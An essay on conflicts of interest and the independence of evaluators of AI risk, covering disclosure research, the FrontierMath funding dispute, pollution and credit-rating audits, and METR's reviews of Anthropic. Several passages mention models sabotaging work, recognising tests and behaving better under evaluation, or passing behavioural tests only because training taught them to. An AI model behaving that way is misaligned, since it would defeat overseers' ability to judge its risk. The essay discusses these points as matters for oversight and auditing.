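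Estimates of AI risk are closer to the doctor's case. Experts disagree so widely that nobody can show that an executive who says 1% is lying, and feedback may never arrive. Even when it does, reputation may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse.

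The effect of disclosure may depend on professional norms. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where people expected advisers to put clients first, and worsened it where they expected advisers to serve themselves. A safety evaluator might therefore respond better to a disclosure rule than a company's sales staff would.

### What audiences do with a declaration

Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Each doctor read three, which differed in funding and rigour. The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they trusted company-funded trials less than equally rigorous trials with government funding or no named funder. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* explains the results, which were published in 2012.

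Discounting a study's findings because a company funded it may be sensible, since readers can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data or left other trials unpublished, and medical studies tend to favour their sponsors. But the funder's name doesn't tell readers how much to discount the findings. If they discount all company-funded studies equally, a company gets less credit for funding a rigorous one.

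Two later experiments found no clear drop in readers' trust after disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French doctors summaries of real trials. Confidence was 0.4 points out of 10 lower when the summaries declared both the funding and the authors' interests. That difference could be due to chance, though the study was designed to detect only a large effect. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found that 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated an invented trial's credibility at 4.6 out of 10 with company funding and 4.8 without, although they strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results.

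The doctors in Kesselheim's study each compared three summaries, which may have made differences between funders easier to notice. The French and Dutch doctors each read only one. People usually come across an AI company's safety report on its own too, so they may overlook the conflict of interest even if they distrust company research in general.

Patients react even less. The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires companies to report nearly everything worth about $10 or more that they give to doctors, for publication on a website. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor's record. In a field experiment with about 1,900 patients, the Cleveland Clinic wrote to some of them before their appointments if their doctor had industry ties worth $20,000 or more. Afterwards 57% of the patients it wrote to knew about the ties, but as a group they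 trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and cancelled no more appointments. Finding another doctor is a lot of trouble, so patients have a reason to decide that the money doesn't matter.

Disclosure can even make advice more persuasive. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he didn't, because the admission made him seem more expert. Saying "I work at Anthropic and own shares" could likewise make a warning about AI, or a reassurance, more persuasive.

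People may also follow advice they distrust to avoid offending the adviser. On a ferry, a man offered passengers $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the ticket, 20% took it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% took it, although they trusted him less. In another experiment, compliance with bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. A parliamentary committee questioning AI experts should therefore circulate a written list of their interests beforehand, instead of asking them to declare their shares at the hearing.

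### Undeclared ties in AI research

Medical journal editors recommend that every author fill in a standard form on conflicts of interest. Since 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has required authors to declare who funded a paper and any related financial interests outside it. Reviewers judge the paper without seeing this declaration, because NeurIPS instructs authors in its template to leave it out of the anonymous version, where naming a funder could reveal who the authors are.

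Rules also fail when researchers don't think they have anything to declare. Meta has funded more people than there are papers acknowledging its money, which suggests that many ties go undeclared, though some recipients may have written nothing relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found papers whose authors acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests. They also found academics who had substantial funding from a company and still edited or reviewed research relevant to it. They attribute this mostly to lax norms. Authors disagree about whether past funding or special access to a company's data counts as an interest.

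Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals ask authors about their interests several times during publication, share a database of those interests, and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose them. Retraction seems too harsh when an author forgot to report a travel grant, but a shared database would catch many omissions without anyone having to prove bad faith.

### The FrontierMath case

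In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored below 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch AI released the fifth version of its paper, the first to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems hadn't known about the company's role. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all except a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement,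 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, although it could have told all of them.

Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Gary Marcus had called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong replied that OpenAI could keep that promise and still gain an advantage by testing many experimental versions on the problems and developing whichever did best. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine, but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

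None of this proves that the score was inflated. But for anyone interpreting the score, OpenAI's access to the answers mattered more than its funding, and the December acknowledgement explicitly mentioned neither the access nor the funding. The delay also denied the mathematicians a choice, since some might have refused to help an AI company improve its models. A rule requiring disclosure from the start might have changed the contract, since Besiroglu later said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness.

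Epoch AI now discloses far more than it used to. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The page also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not how much each company paid, so readers can't tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI also says that it invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, which few readers would have guessed.

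### What a useful declaration would name

Authors often declare only who paid for the paper in question. For AI risk, other interests can matter more.

| Interest | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The company, a rough value, and when the holder can sell | A few hundred dollars in an index fund is a much weaker motive than $3 million in one company |
| Employment | Recent employers, and any job offer or application | Someone who hopes to join a company may avoid criticising it |
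| Grants | The funder, its share of the budget, and any right to approve the findings | A group that gets 80% of its income from one donor can hardly afford to lose it |
| Model access | What the company provided, on what terms, and whether it can withdraw it | An evaluator may need the same access for its next study |

Publishing exact shareholdings would invade people's privacy, but publishing broad bands, such as $100,000 to $1 million, would inform readers almost as well. The declaration should appear before the findings, because Sah's experiments suggest that readers use a disclosure better when they have time to think about it first.

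Safety organisations should declare their interests in the same way, including grants from donors who fear AI and any shares their staff or donors hold in AI companies. Many safety researchers would name Coefficient Giving. The repetition could lead readers to stop noticing, but it would also show them that ten alarming papers with the same funder may not be ten independent opinions.

One-sided disclosure could also distort the public's view of the risk. Suppose company researchers put it at 2% and safety researchers at 20%, and a reader who trusts both equally settles on 11%. If only the company researchers declare their interests, and the reader responds by giving them half as much weight, the reader's estimate rises to 14% without any new evidence about AI.

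## Independence rules for auditors and evaluators

Disclosure lets readers know that an evaluator depends on the company it is judging, but doesn't reduce that dependence. Independence rules are meant to remove it by changing who picks the evaluator, who pays, and who checks the work. AI companies increasingly rely on third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or review their safety claims, so these rules could affect much of what the public learns about AI risk.

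In most industries the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting bad news and gain several by being known as lenient. Existing rules limit the damage without changing this arrangement. American accountants can't own shares in the companies they audit, for example, and a board created by a 2002 law inspects their work and can fine them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no market in which the audited party doesn't hire its auditor directly, and they worked with an Indian regulator to create one.

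### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the water and air, and reports to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

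The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A random half of them switched to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

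Near the end, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just under the limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell there. The table covers all the pollutants, and its last two rows are calculated on the assumption that auditors never reported a false violation.

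| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reported pass was genuine | 66% | 92% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was really within the limit only from 56% to 66%, so it gave the regulator very little information. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors.

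Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Honest audits changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

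### Which part of the reform worked

The plants received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which may be a sign of its effect, but the pay began for the whole group at once, and something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise re-check.

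Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from an AI company and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points. A false pass is then worth $600,000 to the evaluator. If a re-check has a 20% chance of exposing it, the penalty must exceed $3 million to deter the evaluator. If someone other than the company assigns and pays the evaluator, a false pass is worth nothing unless the company offers a bribe, so a small penalty is enough. But an assigned evaluator whom nobody checks could still take the fee and make up the results.

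Accounting provides separate evidence on re-checks. Some countries allowed the American audit board to inspect their auditors, and others refused. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors from the two groups of countries and found that those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail. Their clients still chose and paid them, so inspection seems to help even without the rest of the Gujarat reform.

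Gujarat's auditors often knew that their numbers were false, so the reform corrected insincere reports. An AI evaluator is more likely to sincerely hold a belief that favours the client, as the forensic experts did in Murrie and colleagues' experiment even though their fee was fixed. Paying evaluators from a pool might not correct this bias. Random assignment by a neutral body is more likely to, because the evaluator then has no side to favour.

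### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Most charge the borrower, known as the issuer, and a few charge investors instead. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. They found, as Duflo and colleagues note, that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

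Moody's and Standard & Poor's began charging issuers at different times, which allows a cleaner comparison. Moody's switched in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The rise came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the incentive to inflate ratings was greatest. A higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one, but the timing makes it unlikely that Standard & Poor's was just correcting ratings that had been too harsh.

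It is less clear who could fill the investors' role for AI. Shareholders in an AI company benefit from a reassuring report, much as existing bondholders dislike downgrades. Insurers are better candidates because they lose money on claims when they underestimate a risk, but this incentive to be accurate wouldn't extend to the risk of extinction.

### Proposed standards for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for auditing the leading AI companies. Auditors would see confidential material, including a model's internal workings and records of how the company made decisions, and would interview staff. They would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, which could correct skewed evidence as well as insincere reports.

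The plan would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and it would impose a waiting period on people moving between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction. It would also standardize contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. A stricter version could bar the people who lead an audit from owning any of the company's shares, and require the rest of the team to declare their ties to it. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum terms for access, independence and transparency. If most evaluators insist on these terms, a company can't easily find one that will accept worse.

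None of these rules stops a company from choosing and paying its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and would probably gain from a larger audit market.

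The plan grades audits by four levels of assurance. The first describes the best current practice. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither it nor the third is feasible yet.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. A model may score well on behavioural tests only because training taught it to pass them. The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit and an agreed way of measuring each pollutant, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

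Brundage and colleagues think that publishing more information isn't enough, because much of the relevant information has to stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it. Cotra worries that the field can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. Which policy is better depends on whether experts already know how to interpret the evidence. If they do, a trusted auditor can interpret it on the public's behalf, but otherwise secrecy prevents the arguments through which they might learn. The case for confidential audits is strong for risks such as model theft, where there are established security practices, but Cotra's worry seems more serious for estimates of catastrophe.

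### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord set no dates. After a meeting with its signatories on 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

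A company with only four weeks to find an auditor will probably choose one it already knows. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without such rules, an auditor could help a company design its safety controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the review. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

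Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from inside the audit industry, argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms have an obvious interest in rules that keep cheaper rivals out. But evidence from Gujarat supports the commentators' argument, since the going price there was too low to pay for an honest audit. It also suggests the rules they ask for would not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and still reported only about a third of violations. Neither commentator's firm would obviously gain from the more effective reform, in which clients lose the right to choose their auditors.

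### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best record of an outside evaluator at work inside an AI company comes from METR, the nonprofit that calculated how close Anthropic was to its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR read both the full and the redacted drafts. It welcomed the process as a step towards rigorous scrutiny, but warned that the methods wouldn't hold up against a company that tried to game the review.

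METR became more critical in 2026. Its May review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and its earlier research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

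In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

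That doubt makes METR's agreement weaker evidence than it looks. If a reviewer would accept a true claim of low risk 95% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, the reviewer's acceptance should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to only 61%. METR's reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models become more capable, because a claim of low risk will then depend on the safeguards and training that METR found unconvincing.

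On 5 November METR published two more documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The other assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

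METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on an internal index of test scores, gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Unlike most company announcements, this gives readers enough detail to see that "twice as fast" is a rough judgment.

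### Dependence through access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. Its payment policy is so far stricter than Epoch AI's, which does paid work for four AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. Anthropic has begun giving METR "employee-like access", and also works with SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced in late 2025 that it would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude, so it has a commercial interest in Claude's success even if it holds no Anthropic shares.

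An evaluator that accepts no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR can't study unreleased models or internal records unless Anthropic lets it in, and a harsh report could make Anthropic less likely to do so again. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not, arguing that METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't revoke. METR is also socially close to the people it reviews. It discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

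Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Even with legal powers, embedded supervisors can become too friendly with the people they watch. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work from before the financial crisis, and its staff told him that its supervisors were too deferential to the firms they oversaw. Evaluators without legal powers have more reason to defer.

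METR's record is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would be unlikely to call a report far from adequate, or to tell the public that the company might have crossed its own threshold. But in each of its autumn reviews METR has agreed that the risk was low, the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have published the opposite conclusion as readily.

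The company also controls what METR can publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but it leaves readers with little means of checking METR's judgment. METR did negotiate the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, which at least helps readers see how much they are taking on trust.

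METR reported two cases in which the material Anthropic withheld was less reassuring than the public version. In the first, unpublished examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In the second, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the August risk report that AI was more than doubling the pace of research, which it had denied in the public version. However, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double, and the company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public would have known neither fact without an outside reader, so access has a real benefit even when the company grants it on its own terms.

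### A government evaluator

A public body could operate without companies' money, and a law could give it access. The closest US equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. But a government evaluator depends on whoever sets its budget and appoints its director.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) cited two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The government had hired and fired one CAISSI director within days in April. The next resigned after a few months, and CAISSI has had only an acting head since. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its reports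 on the safety of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

Critics fear that officials will soften or bury CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others say that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen, since an evaluator with a larger budget would have more to lose by publishing an unwelcome finding, and President Trump has already called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. But the new reporting line may not explain the missing reports, because CAISSI had stopped publishing by August and the two officials described the request as recent. CAISSI is also part of a government department, so it was never independent of the president the way a central bank is.

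A weak public evaluator makes private audits less useful too. In Gujarat, the auditors' readings went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could publish redacted audits while sharing the full version with their boards and, in some cases, regulators. That would solve much of the redaction problem in METR's November assessment, but only if a regulator had the staff to understand the full version and the freedom to act on it.

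### The AI arrangements and the Gujarat design

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | Pay for accuracy | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool, fixed fee | Independent engineers, 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year | State regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Nobody | No | Anthropic |
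| White House Accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Nobody specified | No | The company and a committee of its board |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Company, under standard terms | Usually the company, until someone finds a better model | An "auditor of auditors" | No, but could lose accreditation | Boards and sometimes regulators |
| CAISSI | The government does the testing | Taxpayers | Nobody | No | Mostly the companies, since co-operation is voluntary |

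METR's payment arrangement is the closest to Gujarat's, and the *Frontier AI Auditing* plan has the closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks. The Accord has none of the four features. No AI arrangement takes the choice of evaluator away from the company, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

The Accord's six companies could copy more of the design without a new law. They could pay equal shares into a fund. A body with no stake in AI could then draw each company's evaluator from an approved list and pay the evaluator a fixed fee from the fund. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones. A company would then gain nothing by looking for a lenient evaluator, and a harsh report would not reduce an evaluator's chance of future work.

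Some parts of the Gujarat audit scheme would transfer badly to AI. A pollution auditor needs about a day for each visit, but METR needed eleven weeks to understand one aspect of one company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's business. Three years might suit AI, though longer assignments also give auditors and company staff time to become friends. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to draw from, while few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of their staff know one another. Assigning evaluators at random changes little if they all share the same assumptions.

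The factories had also known when their auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because the model itself may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Random assignment does not prevent this, and a second team that repeats the same test will get the same misleading result.

Re-checks and pay for accuracy would also work only for things that two teams can measure separately, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack or how many harmful requests get past its safeguards. The probability of catastrophe can't be measured this way, because a second team could only offer another opinion. Paying evaluators to match that opinion would reward agreement, as reciprocal scoring does.

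A trial could show how much it matters, for the measurable part, who chooses the evaluator. Each of the six companies could divide its safety testing into 20 areas, choose the evaluator for ten picked at random, and accept an assigned evaluator for the rest. A second team would repeat all 120 sets of tests. If company-chosen evaluators reported fewer failures than the second team did, and assigned evaluators didn't, the difference would measure how much more lenient evaluators are when companies choose them.

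## Red teams and paid critics

A second opinion can't measure the probability of catastrophe, but it can show that the first opinion rests on weak arguments. Some organisations therefore pay people to attack their conclusions. A red team, as the term is used here, consists of people whose job is to show that an organisation's judgment about a risk is wrong. (AI companies use the same phrase for people who try to break through a model's safeguards, which is a different job.)

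A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against whatever the group favours, while a sincere dissenter believes the objection. A standing team criticises the organisation's work year-round. An open prize pays any outsider who submits a good enough argument. If Petra's company appointed a devil's advocate, a colleague whose own estimate is also 4% might have to argue for 20%. A prize could attract someone whose estimate has been 20% for years but who has never seen the company's test results.

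### Experiments with assigned critics

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had small teams of business students work out a strategy for a company. In some teams, half the members wrote a plan and the other half criticised it without offering an alternative (devil's advocacy). In others, the second half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions and then debated the first half (dialectical inquiry). The remaining teams talked until they reached a consensus.

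Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of teams using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy higher than those of consensus teams. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. But the consensus teams were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together, which may help explain why organisations don't use the other two methods more often.

*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared teams' work with what their members produced alone. Teams that argued did better than their average member, but teams that sought consensus didn't. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers, and the teams that argued again made better decisions.

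Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. This was a fairly undemanding comparison, because the people who didn't hear one had usually received an expert's advice and no criticism of it. Judges also often decided which plans were better, because nobody carried them out. Some experiments did score predictions against a known answer, which is closer to what matters for AI risk, but the answers were available within the experiment.

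De Dreu and Weingart's own results are less encouraging. They pooled studies of working teams and found that teams that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse. Failing teams may have more to argue about, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that an afternoon's experiment predicts how years of criticism would affect an organisation.

### Sincere dissent and role-play

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters that a critic believes his own argument. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups a third person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked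 him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments, and the dissenter's were identical in both versions.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, while those who had heard sincere dissent thought more widely. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent did better than devil's advocacy whether or not participants knew the advocate's real opinion, and even when the advocate actually held the assigned position.

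Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. Petra could listen to a colleague play devil's advocate for a 20% estimate, think of four replies, and end up more confident in her own estimate of 4%.

These experiments don't show that sincere dissent makes people more accurate, because a compensation award has no correct value and a longer list of thoughts can contain more bad ones. De Dreu and Weingart do cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. The evidence suggests that an assigned critic is better than none and a sincere one is probably better still. No experiment appears to have compared them on forecasts of a rare disaster.

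### Team B

In 1976 the American government tried using sincere dissenters to assess the Soviet nuclear threat. A board of presidential advisers thought the official intelligence estimates had played down the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, let three groups of outsiders examine the same secret data as the government's analysts. Two groups studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B."

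Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the team's organisers "deliberately selected" analysts known to take a darker view of Soviet aims than the official one. The organisers asked them whether a good case could be made that those aims were more threatening than the official estimates implied. After twelve weeks, the team concluded that it could. It accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. It argued that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

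In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff checks Team B's criticisms against later evidence and finds that virtually all of them were wrong. On several important points, Team B had revised the official figures to show greater danger. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235, and it expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate arms treaties, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the bomber count doesn't depend on his judgment.

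American intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, and Team B treated even this as ominous. That was a mistake, because if signs of such a method would have been evidence that it existed, then finding none was at least weak evidence that it didn't. Some arguments about deceptive AI make the same mistake.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the choice of critics had "predetermined" the outcome, and recommended that future critics represent a broad range of opinion. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed. He wrote that the point was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking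 which side was right about the Soviet Union.

Although Moynihan has a point that a red team that agrees with the official view is useless, readers can learn very little from the verdict of a team chosen for its opinion. Suppose such a team had a 95% chance of reporting that the threat was underestimated if it was, and an 85% chance if it wasn't. That report should raise a reader's confidence that the threat was underestimated from 50% to only 53%. If the team endorsed the official estimates instead, that confidence should fall to 25%. The team's arguments might still be valuable, but someone would have to check them one by one.

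Official estimates had been too low in the 1960s, when analysts failed to foresee how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. But Garthoff reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. Team B was therefore pushing the analysts further in the direction of their existing error. A foundation that hired critics to correct its past complacency about AI could make the same mistake, as could a company that hired them to correct past alarmism.

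The two technical teams did better. The Senate committee found that they and the government's analysts had a real exchange of ideas, perhaps because they could settle more of their differences with data. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate Soviet objectives with famous and articulate opponents, and neither side changed its position much. Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, but its conclusions leaked to the press. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how influential Americans argued that Moscow wanted the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike, a claim also prominent in Team B's report.

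### Reviewers inside an AI company

Anthropic has a standing red team for its safety claims, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In 2025 it asked the team to review the pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 that METR also reviewed, and it published the internal review beside the report (Anthropic, 2025). The report's writers said they largely agreed with both reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and they listed some possible improvements in an appendix. They published without waiting to resolve the remaining disagreements.

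*Sabotage Risk Report*, an unofficial summary, says that both sets of reviewers, including the internal one, endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, while questioning some of the arguments and evidence. It also says that the text went through several rounds of revision with them, so they may have changed the report a good deal before anyone outside saw it. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the first draft's risk estimate alongside the final one.

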